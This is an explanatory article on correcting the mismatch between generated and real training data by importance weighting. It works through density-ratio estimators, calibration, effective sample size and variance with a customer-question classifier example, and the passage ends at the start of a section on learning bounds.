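# Importance weighting of synthetic training data with a small labelled real sample

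## What goes wrong when generated data differ from real data, and how do weights correct it?

Importance weighting is a statistical method for using data from one distribution in place of data from another. It multiplies each example's contribution to an average by a factor called the importance weight. Kinds of example that are too rare in the data count for more, and kinds that are too common count for less. The method comes from survey statistics and computer simulation. More recently, machine learning researchers have applied it to synthetic or generated data, meaning training examples produced by a model or simulator.

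A firm might want a classifier to sort customer questions by subject, such as refunds, deliveries or passwords. Its staff have labelled 300 real questions by hand. A large language model writes another 10,000, each with a label, and the firm trains its classifier on those.

Training a classifier on generated text is a sensible approach to try. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), generated examples helped substantially with topic classification and intent classification, which means working out what the writer of a message wants. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025), simple classifiers trained entirely on generated text were sometimes competitive with those trained on real text.

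Language models do not write as customers do. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had 24 language-model simulators act as users of an AI assistant. They sorted the real and simulated conversations into 500 clusters of similar behaviour and compared how often each cluster occurred. On coding tasks, the divergence between the best simulator and real users was about 0.25, compared with 0.03 between two sets of real users, on a measure where zero means identical distributions. Every simulator was given the real users' goals, so the gap came more from how people ask and respond than from what they wanted.

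Real inputs also change with the setting. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that people write less politely and less grammatically to chatbots than to human agents. They trained an intent classifier on 13,000 messages to human agents and tested it on messages to chatbots. Adding both terse and elaborate rewrites of the training messages raised accuracy by a relative 2.9%. Training on the terse rewrites alone lowered it by 2.6%, even though people write tersely to chatbots. The effects are modest, but the second suggests that data can resemble the target in average style and still lack its range.

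### Two distributions and an average

Q is the distribution that produces the generated questions and their labels. P is the target distribution of real questions, with correct labels, that the classifier will receive in use. The 10,000 generated examples are a sample from Q, and the 300 labelled real examples (the real sample) come from P.

A loss function measures how badly a classifier did on one example. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training normally uses a smoother loss, such as the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The average loss under P, written E_P[loss], counts each possible example in proportion to its frequency in P. With the 0-or-1 loss, this average is the error rate customers will experience.

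Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the generated examples, which estimates E_Q[loss]. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) point out in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that this is a biased estimate of the loss under the target distribution. Generating a million questions instead of 10,000 would not remove this bias, because a larger sample only brings the average closer to E_Q[loss].

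Suppose that questions come in just two types, short and long, with these frequencies and error rates:

| Type of question | Share of generated data | Share of real data | Weight | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 5% |
| Long | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 25% |

The classifier gets 400 of the 8,000 short generated questions wrong (5%) and 500 of the 2,000 long ones (25%), so its error rate on the generated questions is 9%. Half of the questions from real customers are long, so its error rate on real questions is the average of 5% and 25%, which is 15%.

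The weight of each type is its real share divided by its generated share, which gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for short questions and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for long ones. With these weights, the 400 mistakes on short questions count as 250 and the 500 on long questions count as 1,250. The total is 1,500 out of 10,000, or 15%, which is the true error rate.

The correction can also change which classifier looks best. A second classifier that gets 10% of short questions and 14% of long ones wrong has an unweighted error rate of 10.8%, compared with 9% for the first, but a weighted rate of 12%, compared with 15%. A firm that used the unweighted rates to choose between them would pick the worse classifier.

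### What has to stay the same

The arithmetic is correct only if the classifier errs on a quarter of long questions, whether a customer or a language model wrote them. That might not hold, because generated long questions may be easier than real ones, or the labels may follow different rules in the two data sets. In the first case, the weights need to depend on more than length.

In covariate shift, only the inputs, which statisticians call covariates, differ. If x is an input, y is its label, and p and q are probabilities under P and Q, then covariate shift means that p(x) and q(x) differ while p(y|x) = q(y|x). A given question therefore has the same chance of each label under both distributions. Amos Storkey gives a medical example in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but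 it does not change the risk of lung cancer for someone with given smoking habits.

Wrong labels are a different problem, because weighting an example more or less heavily does not correct its label. For example, if the language model writes a question about a late parcel and labels it "refund", q(y|x) itself is wrong.

A change in class frequencies is another kind of difference, and is easier to confuse with covariate shift. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, call it target shift and define it as a change in how common each label is, while the inputs within each label keep their distribution. The firm might have asked for equal numbers of refund and payout questions when real customers ask about payouts three times as often as refunds. If the message "where is my money?" is equally common within both classes, it is a refund question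 half the time in the generated data but only a quarter of the time among real customers. The label rule p(y|x) has therefore changed, and the appropriate weight is the ratio of class frequencies, p(y)/q(y). The rule stays fixed only when the text of every question determines its label, and then the shift in class frequencies is also a covariate shift.

### The weighting identity

Under covariate shift the correct weight for an input is the density ratio, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), which measures how much more common that input is in real data than in generated data. The claim is that

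E_P[loss] = E_Q[w(x) · loss]

for any fixed classifier. The proof takes four lines. The sums run over all inputs x and labels y, and for continuous inputs integrals take their place.

1. E_P[loss] = Σ p(x) · p(y|x) · loss(x, y). This is the definition of the average, with the probability of each pair split into the probability of the input and that of the label given the input.
2. = Σ p(x) · q(y|x) · loss(x, y). This step uses the shared label rule, p(y|x) = q(y|x).
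3. = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(y|x) · loss(x, y). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, provided that q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) is. This proviso is the support condition.
4. = E_Q[w(x) · loss]. The factors q(x) and q(y|x) together give the probability of a pair under Q, so the sum is an average over generated data.

The firm can estimate an average under Q because it has 10,000 draws from Q. It multiplies the loss on each generated question by w(x), averages the results, and trains the classifier to minimize that average. The proof doesn't depend on the kind of classifier or the choice of loss, but it assumes that w(x) is known. In practice it isn't, so the firm has to estimate the ratio from its samples.

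### When a kind of question never appears

The support condition requires that every kind of input found in real data can also occur in generated data, but not the reverse. If the language model writes flowery questions that no customer would send, p(x) is zero, so the weight is zero and generating them only wastes compute. Weights can correct for generated behaviour that real users rarely show, but not for real behaviour that the generated data miss, and Mehri and colleagues saw both problems in their simulators.

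In the same example, a tenth of real customers might paste in an error message from the firm's app, a kind of question the generator never writes. If the other 90% of real questions split evenly between short and long, the correct weights become 0.5625 and 2.25, and the weighted error rate is 13.5%. The true rate could be anywhere from 13.5% to 23.5%, depending on how often the classifier gets the pasted messages wrong, and the generated data contain no information about that.

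The only clue to the missing tenth is that the correct weights average 0.9 over the generated data instead of 1. Many practical methods force the average to be 1, which in this case brings the estimate back to 15% and removes the clue.

Gretton and colleagues, in a chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, call reweighting "impossible" when the condition fails, because the loss on the missing inputs could be anything. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* that a sufficiently flexible family of classifiers contains one that is almost perfect on the generated distribution and almost as wrong as possible on the part of the real distribution that the generator misses. No amount of generated data can reveal this failure, because it occurs only on inputs that the generator never produces.

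They also deliberately built such a classifier, using 32,200 generated counterparts of real photographs. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on generated images and up to 99.25% on real ones. Among models they trained in the ordinary way, those with lower error on generated images tended to have lower error on real ones too. Their theory also gives some reason for optimism, because it bounds the extra error when both the classifier and the true label probabilities change only gradually from one input to the next. The bound depends on how often real inputs are far from the generated ones.

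Odunlami and colleagues add that the support condition can hardly be verified in realistic settings. For text, the condition may hold in theory, because a language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives almost any question some positive probability. But a question with a one-in-ten-million chance will almost certainly not appear among 10,000 generated questions. Questions that appear too rarely also cause problems. If a kind of question makes up 10% of real data and 0.1% of generated data, its correct weight is 100, and about ten of the 10,000 generated examples carry a tenth of the total weight in the average.

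### Where the method comes from

The identity is much older than generated training data. Kimura and Hino trace it to importance sampling, which Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described around 1950 in work on simulating particles. Someone who needs an average under one distribution draws samples from a more convenient one and weights each sample by the ratio of the two densities. The person running the simulation normally picks the second distribution and can calculate both densities. The firm with the customer questions, however, has only some control over Q through its prompts and cannot write down p(x).

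Survey statisticians developed the same method for a different problem. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson weighted each person or household in a sample by one divided by its chance of selection. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, explain that such a weight is usually interpreted as the number of units in the population that the sampled unit represents. Under this interpretation, each long question in the firm's generated data represents 2.5 questions in a real set of the same size, and each short one represents 0.625 of a question.

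Hidetoshi Shimodaira brought these ideas to prediction and coined the term covariate shift. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that the density ratio is the best weight in large samples when the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true relation between input and label. When the model can represent it, equal weights are best. Shimodaira later wrote that the paper's focus was a criterion for choosing weights between these two extremes, as suits samples of moderate size, rather than the weighting itself. Such a compromise is still needed. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) calls density-ratio weighting "a widely adopted strategy", but *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that it can be unstable in finite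 samples.

### What the 300 real questions are for

Using the identity requires p(x), and the firm's only evidence about p(x) is its real sample of 300 questions. But the firm could also train on those questions directly, since they come from the right distribution and have correct labels. It could use them for tuning, for example to decide how long to train or how much to trust the largest weights. It also needs some of them for a final test, because an error rate computed from weighted generated data is only as accurate as the weights.

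These uses compete for the same real questions. If the true error rate is 15%, a test on all 300 questions has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 2 percentage points. A test on 100 has a standard error of about 3.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the two classifiers compared earlier. Weight estimates also become less precise with fewer questions. In the two-type example, the weight of 2.5 has a standard error of about 0.14 when estimated from 300 real questions and 0.25 when estimated from 100. That is tolerable, but real questions differ in far more ways than length, and each further distinction divides the same sample into smaller groups. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes how weights inherit noise from a reference sample that is a poor copy of the target, which destabilises training.

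Using every question for every purpose doesn't solve the problem, because testing the classifier on questions that helped set the weights or train it tends to overstate its performance. Under covariate shift, the density ratio involves only inputs, so estimating it requires real questions but not their labels. If the firm keeps an archive of unlabelled customer messages, it can estimate the weights from those and save the 300 labelled questions for work that needs labels.

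## How are weights estimated from a few hundred real examples?

In the example with short and long questions, the firm could estimate the density ratio by counting questions of each type in the two samples. Counting works there because both types are common, but most detailed combinations of length, subject, tone and spelling will occur once or never among 300 examples.

One extension is to estimate p(x) and q(x) separately with a statistical model and then divide. Huang, Smola and colleagues warn in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* that small errors in the denominator can produce very large weights. Suppose a kind of question makes up 2% of real data and 1% of generated data, so its correct weight is 2. If the firm estimates the generated share as 0.2%, the weight becomes 10, although the estimate is off by less than one percentage point.

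Estimating a density also gets much harder as the number of features grows. *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2009) compared methods on two normal distributions that differed only in the mean of one feature. As the number of features rose from 1 to 20, the error from dividing two density estimates rose sharply, while most methods that estimate the ratio directly had much smaller errors. The two-density method had to model the extra features even though they had no effect on the true ratio.

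Awaya, Xu and Ma (2025), in *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios*, explain that the ratio of two densities is often easier to estimate than the densities themselves. The two distributions tend to resemble each other, so their ratio is simpler than either density. For example, generated and real questions share most of their grammar and vocabulary, so a ratio estimator only has to learn where they differ.

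Four direct methods are in common use, and all of them need the real sample's inputs but not its labels. In papers on these methods, the "training" sample usually corresponds to the generated sample and the "test" sample to the real one.

### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues introduced, weights the generated data so that its feature averages match those of the real data. Suppose the only feature is 1 for long questions and 0 for short ones. Its average is 0.5 in the real data and 0.2 in the generated data, so long questions need a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the weights must also average 1, short questions get 0.625, and both weights are correct.

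Kimura and Hino note that matching a finite number of averages does not guarantee the true ratio. For example, two sets of questions can have the same average length when one set contains only medium questions and the other only very short and very long ones. Kernel mean matching therefore matches a very large family of features at once, by means of a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel

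k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. With this kernel and unlimited data, the density ratio is the only set of weights that matches every average, provided that the support condition holds.

Write x₁, …, x_m for the generated inputs, x′₁, …, x′_n for the real ones and β_i for the weight of x_i. The method minimises

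½ Σ_i Σ_j β_i β_j k(x_i, x_j) − Σ_i β_i κ_i, where κ_i = (m/n) Σ_j k(x_i, x′_j).

The first term penalises large weights on many generated questions that resemble one another. The second raises the weights of generated questions that have many close neighbours in the real sample. Near-identical generated questions therefore share the weight that the nearby real questions justify.

Each weight must lie between 0 and a limit B, and the average weight must be within ε of 1. The resulting problem is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. Huang and colleagues set B = 1000 and ε = (√m − 1)/√m in their experiments. With m = 10,000 generated questions, ε is 0.99, so the average weight could be anything from 0.01 to 1.99. The firm would do better to choose a smaller ε.

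The method needs the similarity of every pair of generated questions, which is 100 million numbers for 10,000 questions. It is also hard to tune because there is no simple way to test the weights on held-out data. It gives weights only for the generated inputs in the calculation, not a function that applies to new ones. Users often set σ to the median distance between examples, but this rule led to poor weights in the experiments of Kanamori and colleagues.

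### KLIEP

The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) produces a function that gives a weight for any input. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, build this function from Gaussian bumps:

ŵ(x) = Σ_l α_l k(x, c_l), with every α_l ≥ 0.

The centres c_l are up to 100 inputs drawn at random from the real sample. The ratio is largest where real inputs are common and generated ones are rare, so the function needs the most detail there.

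If ŵ is correct, then ŵ(x)q(x) equals p(x). KLIEP brings this product as close as possible to p(x), as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Only one part of the divergence depends on ŵ, namely −E_P[log ŵ(x)]. The task is therefore to

maximise the average of log ŵ(x) over the real sample, subject to the average of ŵ(x) over the generated sample being 1.

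Without the constraint, doubling every weight would always improve the score. In the two-type example, the method maximises 0.5 log a + 0.5 log b subject to 0.8a + 0.2b = 1, where a is the weight of short questions and b is the weight of long ones. The solution is again a = 0.625 and b = 2.5.

Each iteration moves the coefficients α a small step in the direction that raises the score, shifts them back towards the constraint, sets negative ones to zero, and rescales the rest so that the average weight is exactly 1.

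The firm can choose the kernel width by cross-validation, which means fitting on one part of the data and scoring on the rest. It divides its real sample into five parts, fits ŵ with four of them, and averages log ŵ(x) over the fifth. It repeats this for each candidate width until each part has been held out once, then keeps the width with the highest average score. A width that is too small scores poorly because held-out real questions fall between the bumps and get weights near zero, whose logarithms are strongly negative.

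Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, point out that this procedure works even with little training data, as long as real inputs are plentiful. The firm has plenty of training data but few real inputs. Each part of its real sample contains only 60 questions, so the scores will be noisy. An archive of unlabelled customer messages would help.

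### Least-squares fitting: LSIF and uLSIF

Kanamori and colleagues instead minimise the squared error of the weights, averaged over generated data. The true ratio w is unknown, but expanding the square removes the need for it:

½ E_Q[(ŵ − w)²] = ½ E_Q[ŵ²] − E_Q[ŵ · w] + constant = ½ E_Q[ŵ²] − E_P[ŵ] + constant.

The last step applies the weighting identity, with ŵ in place of the loss. The firm can estimate the first average from generated questions and the second from real questions.

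The method writes ŵ(x) = Σ_l α_l φ_l(x), where the φ_l are again Gaussian bumps centred on real inputs. The quantity to minimise becomes ½ αᵀHα − hᵀα, and each sample supplies one of its two ingredients:

- **H comes from the generated sample.** It is a matrix whose entry (l, l′) is the average of φ_l(x) · φ_l′(x) over the generated inputs.
- **h comes from the real sample.** It is a list whose entry l is the average of φ_l(x) over the real inputs.

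Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) adds a penalty λ Σ α_l and requires every coefficient to be non-negative. The penalty is a form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting noise. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, drops the sign requirement and penalises the squared coefficients. Its solution takes a single line:

α = (H + λI)⁻¹ h,

where I is the identity matrix. Kanamori and colleagues then set any negative coefficients to zero. They recommend uLSIF over LSIF, because their fast algorithm for LSIF accumulated numerical errors.

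In the two-type example, a positive λ makes the weights more even than they should be. Let φ₁ be 1 for short questions and φ₂ be 1 for long ones. Then H has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and both entries of h are 0.5. With λ = 0 the formula gives the correct weights, 0.625 and 2.5. With λ = 0.1 it gives 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. These average 0.78 over the synthetic data, and dividing by that average gives 0.71 and 2.14. The penalty reduces the weight of long questions more because they are rarer in the synthetic data.

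The cross-validation score is half the average of ŵ² on held-out generated inputs minus the average of ŵ on held-out real ones, and lower is better. Kanamori and colleagues derived a formula for this score when one example from each sample is left out at a time. The formula requires no refitting, so trying nine widths with nine values of λ takes little compute.

In the software guide *Covariate shift adjustment*, Gonzalez Poses and Volker apply uLSIF to medical insurance charges. They trained a linear regression on people from southern regions and tested it on people from northern ones, with several hundred people in each group. They estimated the weights only from age, sex, body mass index, number of children and smoking, leaving out the charges. Their software allows negative weights, so they raised any weight below 0.01 to that value. Weighting increased the share of variance that the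 regression explained in the north from 67.2% to 70.1%. A regression fitted to the northern data explained 70.6%, so the weights closed most of the gap. This is a single split of one data set with five input columns, a much easier case than text.

### Estimating the ratio with a domain classifier

To train a domain classifier, the firm pools the real and generated samples, marks each question as real or generated, and fits a model that predicts c(x), the probability that question x is real. Bayes' rule turns this probability into a density ratio. Let N_real and N_generated be the sizes of the two samples, and let π = N_real/(N_real + N_generated) be the share of real questions in the pool.

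1. The probability that a question is real is c(x) = π p(x) / [π p(x) + (1 − π) q(x)].
2. The probability that it is generated is 1 − c(x) = (1 − π) q(x) / [π p(x) + (1 − π) q(x)].
3. Dividing the first by the second cancels the denominators and leaves c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = (N_real/N_generated) · p(x)/q(x).
4. Rearranging gives **w(x) = (N_generated/N_real) × c(x)/(1 − c(x))**.

*Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) presents an approach of this kind that models neither distribution explicitly. *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (Grover, Song and colleagues, 2019) applies the formula to the output of generative models.

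With 10,000 generated and 300 real questions, the factor in front is 33.3:

| Predicted probability of being real | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.34 |
| 0.029 | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | 2.13 |
| 0.50 | 33.3 |
| 0.90 | 300 |

A question with a 6% chance of being real gets more than twice the average weight, because real questions make up 2.9% of the pool.

The simplest suitable classifier is logistic regression, in which the log odds, log(c/(1 − c)), are a weighted sum of the features. Evidence on how it compares with the other methods is mixed. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues found that KLIEP gave significantly better weights, but they did not regularise the logistic regression. Kanamori and colleagues got better results from logistic regression by regularising it. In their tests it was about as accurate as uLSIF, but uLSIF took roughly a fifth of the time.

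In both sets of experiments, 1,000 inputs stood in for the real sample and at most 150 for the generated one, so the results are a weak guide for a firm with 300 real questions and 10,000 generated ones. The better reason to start with logistic regression is that ordinary software can train and tune it, even with hundreds of features.

### Calibration and class imbalance

The formula requires accurate probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, among the questions it gives a 6% chance of being real, about 6% are real. *A Guide to Constraining Effective Field Theories with Machine Learning* (2018) points out that a classifier can separate two classes well without being calibrated, because its output may be only some increasing function of the ratio. If the classifier reports 0.12 instead of the correct 0.06, the weight is 4.5 instead of 2.1. Errors at high probabilities change the weight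 more, as a change from 0.90 to 0.95 raises it from 300 to 633.

*Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) shows that if the classifier at least ranks the questions correctly, its scores still contain enough information to recover the ratio. One way to recover it is to sort held-out questions into bins by score and count the real and generated ones in each. If a bin holds 12% of the real questions and 6% of the generated ones, its questions get a weight of 2. This method divides one estimated density by another, but both are easy to estimate because a score is a single number.

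The firm could also plot the predicted probabilities against the observed shares of real questions and use the curve to correct the predictions. According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), this correction is possible even when the classifier approximates the ratio poorly. The corrected weights are right on average at each score, but questions with the same score get the same weight even if their true ratios differ. A small real sample also limits how detailed the correction can be. For a bin that should hold 30 of the 300 real questions, the standard error of the count is about 17%.

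The loss function used to train the classifier also affects the weights. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) finds that common loss functions favour accuracy on small ratios, although many applications depend more on large ones. It proposes losses that favour accuracy on large ratios.

Many programs can balance the classes by giving the 300 real questions the same total influence on training as the 10,000 generated ones. With balanced classes, c/(1 − c) already estimates the density ratio, so also multiplying by the factor of 33.3 makes every weight 33 times too large. Rescaling the weights to average 1, as *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) does, would correct this mistake.

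Imbalance can also cause regularisation to bias the weights. Awaya and colleagues describe this problem for boosting, which builds a classifier by adding up many small decision trees. Boosting typically starts from a probability of 1/2 for every example and stops before it has fitted the data completely. With the firm's numbers, a probability of 1/2 gives a weight of 33, so stopping early leaves the estimates too close to 33 when they should be close to 1.

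Balancing the classes solves this, because a prediction of 1/2 then corresponds to a weight of 1. Logistic regression avoids the problem without balancing if the penalty excludes the intercept (the constant term). Every prediction then approaches 2.9% as the penalty grows, which also corresponds to a weight of 1. Awaya and colleagues propose a different loss function for trees, which starts from a ratio of 1. Their method was more accurate than the boosted classifier in nearly all their experiments, most clearly when the sample sizes were unequal.

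### Which features the estimator should use

The columns of a table can serve as features, after rescaling so that none dominates the distances. Raw text and images are less suitable because similar examples can be far apart. "Where is my parcel?" and "My order hasn't arrived" share only the word "my", and shifting a photograph slightly changes most of its pixels.

The usual solution is an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a pretrained neural network computes for each input. Inputs with similar content tend to get similar numbers. The network learned these similarities from other data, so they do not have to be learned from the firm's 300 questions. But several hundred features is still a lot for 300 real examples, and using fewer features may give more reliable weights.

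An estimator that uses only embeddings can't correct for differences that the embeddings leave out. For example, if an embedding ignores spelling mistakes, but real customers make more of them and they confuse the firm's topic classifier, the weighted loss will still be too low. The omission does no harm if, among questions with the same embedding, the classifier has the same average loss on real and generated ones. Kimura and Hino describe an alternative called featurised density ratio estimation, which uses an invertible model to map both samples into a space where they are closer together. The mapping loses no information, so it leaves the density ratio unchanged, which ordinary embeddings aren't guaranteed to do.

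Too much detail is also a problem. Grover and colleagues warn that generated images often contain artefacts that let a classifier identify them very confidently, which pushes some weights close to zero and makes the weights more uneven. In text, the artefact might be a style of apostrophe or a perfectly placed question mark. These details have little to do with which questions customers ask, so it makes sense to standardise them in both samples before estimating weights.

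When the samples barely overlap, the ratio becomes hard to estimate. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (Xu, Wei and Ma, 2025) therefore compares p(x) with an equal mixture of the two distributions. The resulting relative ratio, p(x)/[½p(x) + ½q(x)], always lies between 0 and 2, and for a domain classifier with balanced classes it equals 2c(x). Real questions with values close to 2 are of a kind that the generator rarely or never produces, so the relative ratio is useful for diagnosis, although it is not the correct importance weight.

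### A basic procedure

The steps below use a domain classifier, a reasonable default for text and images. For a table with few columns, uLSIF could replace steps 4 to 7.

1. **Reserve a test set.** Set aside some of the labelled real examples and do not use them in any later step. If the firm reserves 100 of its 300 questions, N_real is 200 and the factor in the formula becomes 50. Unlabelled real inputs, if there are any, can be added to the 200.
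2. **Clean the inputs.** Remove the labels and anything that merely records where an example came from, such as file names. Apply the same formatting to both samples.
3. **Compute the features.** Run the same pretrained embedding model on every input, and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the pooled data.
4. **Choose the penalty.** Divide each sample at random into five parts, keeping near-duplicates together. For each candidate penalty, train a logistic regression on four parts of both samples, with no class balancing and no penalty on the intercept. Score it on the remaining parts by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct origin. Keep the penalty with the lowest average over the five rounds.
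5. **Predict out of sample.** With that penalty, record c(x) for every example from the one classifier of the five that did not train on it. This is called cross-fitting.
6. **Check the calibration.** Sort the examples into five to ten bins by c(x), and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of real examples. If they differ by more than chance would explain, fit a smooth increasing curve from predictions to observed shares and replace each c(x) by its value on the curve.
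7. **Calculate the weights.** For each generated example, compute w(x) = (N_generated/N_real) × c(x)/(1 − c(x)).
8. **Record the average weight, then rescale.** The average should be close to 1. A value well below 1 may mean that the generator misses some kinds of real input, though poor calibration can have the same effect. Then divide all the weights by their average.
9. **Compare the weighted data with the real data.** Calculate simple quantities that were not among the features, such as message length or the share of messages that mention a price, in the real sample and in the weighted generated sample. If weighting does not bring them closer, return to step 3 and try other features. Also read the 20 generated examples with the largest weights, since they may reveal a formatting quirk that step 2 missed.
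10. **Train the model.** Multiply the loss on each generated example by its weight and minimise the average. Train a second model with equal weights for comparison, and keep the reserved test set for the final evaluation.

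## How much variance do correct weights add?

If the firm knew the true density ratio for every generated question, its weighted average loss would be right on average. It would usually vary more between generated data sets than an average over equally many real questions, because a minority of the generated questions would carry much of the weight. Estimating the weights adds further error.

### Effective sample size

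The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same variance as the weighted set. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, describe a simple derivation that treats the weights as fixed and the losses as independent with the same variance σ².

1. The weighted average is Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. Its variance is σ² · Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)².
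2. A plain average of n losses has variance σ²/n.
3. The two variances are equal when **n = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²**.

Correct weights average about 1 over N generated examples, so the effective sample size is roughly N/E_Q[w²]. In the example with short and long questions, E_Q[w²] = 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.5625, so the 10,000 generated questions have an effective sample size of about 6,400, which is a modest loss and still far more than 300.

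The formula is only approximate, because real weights are random and related to the losses. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it with the delta method, which replaces a ratio of two random averages with a simpler approximation. Elvira and colleagues show that this derivation needs several more approximations, and doubt that the result is a reasonable estimate of the true figure.

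One weakness of the formula is that it gives an effective size of 6,400 whichever classifier the firm evaluates. The first classifier in the example makes most of its mistakes on long questions, which have the largest weights, and calculating its effective size directly gives about 4,800. The standard error of its weighted error rate is 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.36 for 10,000 real questions.

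The formula also ignores the content of the examples. If the language model wrote the same question fifty times, all fifty copies would count. If the firm drew a new data set from the old one, picking examples in proportion to their weights, the new examples would all have equal weight, so the formula would give the full N however many were duplicates. Elvira and colleagues add that the result always lies between 1 and N, so it cannot show when the true variance is infinite.

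### Small differences in many features

The second moment E_Q[w²] equals E_P[w], the average weight that real inputs would receive, because q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)]² = p(x) · w(x). In the two-type example, half of the real questions would get a weight of 0.625 and half 2.5, which again averages 1.5625. The logarithm of E_Q[w²] is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which measures how far P is from Q and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

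This divergence can be large even when no single feature differs much between P and Q. Suppose each input has d independent features, each normally distributed with variance 1 and with mean 0 under Q and λ under P.

1. For one feature, w(x) = exp(λx − λ²/2), so w(x)² = exp(2λx − λ²).
2. When x is a standard normal variable, exp(tx) has the average exp(t²/2). With t = 2λ, that is exp(2λ²).
3. Therefore E_Q[w²] = exp(2λ² − λ²) = exp(λ²).
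4. With independent features the weights multiply, so E_Q[w²] = exp(dλ²).

For a shift of half a standard deviation in every feature, E_Q[w²] is exp(d/4):

| Number of features | E_Q[w²] | Value of 10,000 generated examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 7,800 |
| 5 | 3.49 | 2,900 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 820 |
| 14 | 33.1 | 300 |
| 20 | 148 | 67 |

With more than 14 such features, the firm would estimate an error rate more precisely from its 300 real questions than from 10,000 generated ones with perfect weights. The added variance depends on the total distance between the distributions rather than the number of features, so a shift of 0.5 in each of 20 features has the same effect as a shift of 2.2 in one.

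Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) prove in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* that adding a feature never reduces the divergence. They also simulated the normal example, training decision trees on a million examples with the correct weights. The error on the target distribution rose as they added features, even though the label depended only on the first one.

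Maia Polo and Vicente then took ten real data sets, padded most of them with random features to reach 32, and split each so that the effective size was below 1% of the training set. Selecting a few informative features and estimating the weights from those gave lower errors than using every feature, often much lower even when the full-feature model had the true weights. They kept only the splits where the shift had harmed performance most, so the experiment is better evidence of the problem than of the typical gain from selecting features. They also warn that dropping features can discard useful information or make p(y|x) differ between the two data sets.

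### When the generator is too narrow

A difference in spread can do more harm than a difference in means. Let Q be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let P have the same mean but variance s².

1. The density ratio is w(x) = (1/s) · exp(x²/2 − x²/2s²).
2. Multiplying its square by q(x) gives a constant times exp(−x² · (1/s² − 1/2)).
3. The area under this curve is finite only if 1/s² is greater than 1/2, which means that s² is less than 2. In that case E_Q[w²] = 1/(s√(2 − s²)).

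The weights have an infinite second moment if the real data have at least twice the variance of the generated data, that is, if the generator's standard deviation is at most 71% of the real one. Too large a standard deviation does much less harm. If it is twice the real one, 10,000 generated examples are worth 6,600 real ones, and if it is ten times the real one, they are still worth 1,400.

When the second moment is infinite, the weighted average still approaches the right value as the data set grows, but unreliably. It tends to be too low until a rare input with a very large weight turns up, and then it jumps. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) gives the example of s = 10, where the largest weight among m examples grows roughly as m^0.99, almost as fast as the data set.

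They also trained classifiers with correct weights on two-dimensional clusters of points. When the standard deviation of the training clusters was 0.75 times that of the target clusters, just above the threshold of 0.71, the error fell fairly quickly as the training set grew. When it was 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples.

Inputs that fall into a few categories can't produce infinite weights, but a narrow generator can still give rare categories very large ones. For example, the rare kind of question mentioned earlier, which has a weight of 100, reduces the effective size of 10,000 examples to about 925. The firm should therefore prompt for more variety rather than less. However, too much variety also reduces the effective size when it affects many features. If the generator had twice the real standard deviation in each of 20 independent features, the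 effective size of the same 10,000 examples would be about three.

### What the learning bound guarantees

The analysis so far applies to a classifier fixed in advance. Training picks the classifier with the lowest weighted loss on the sample, which favours classifiers whose weighted loss happens to be below their true loss. A guarantee for the trained classifier therefore has to hold for every candidate at once.

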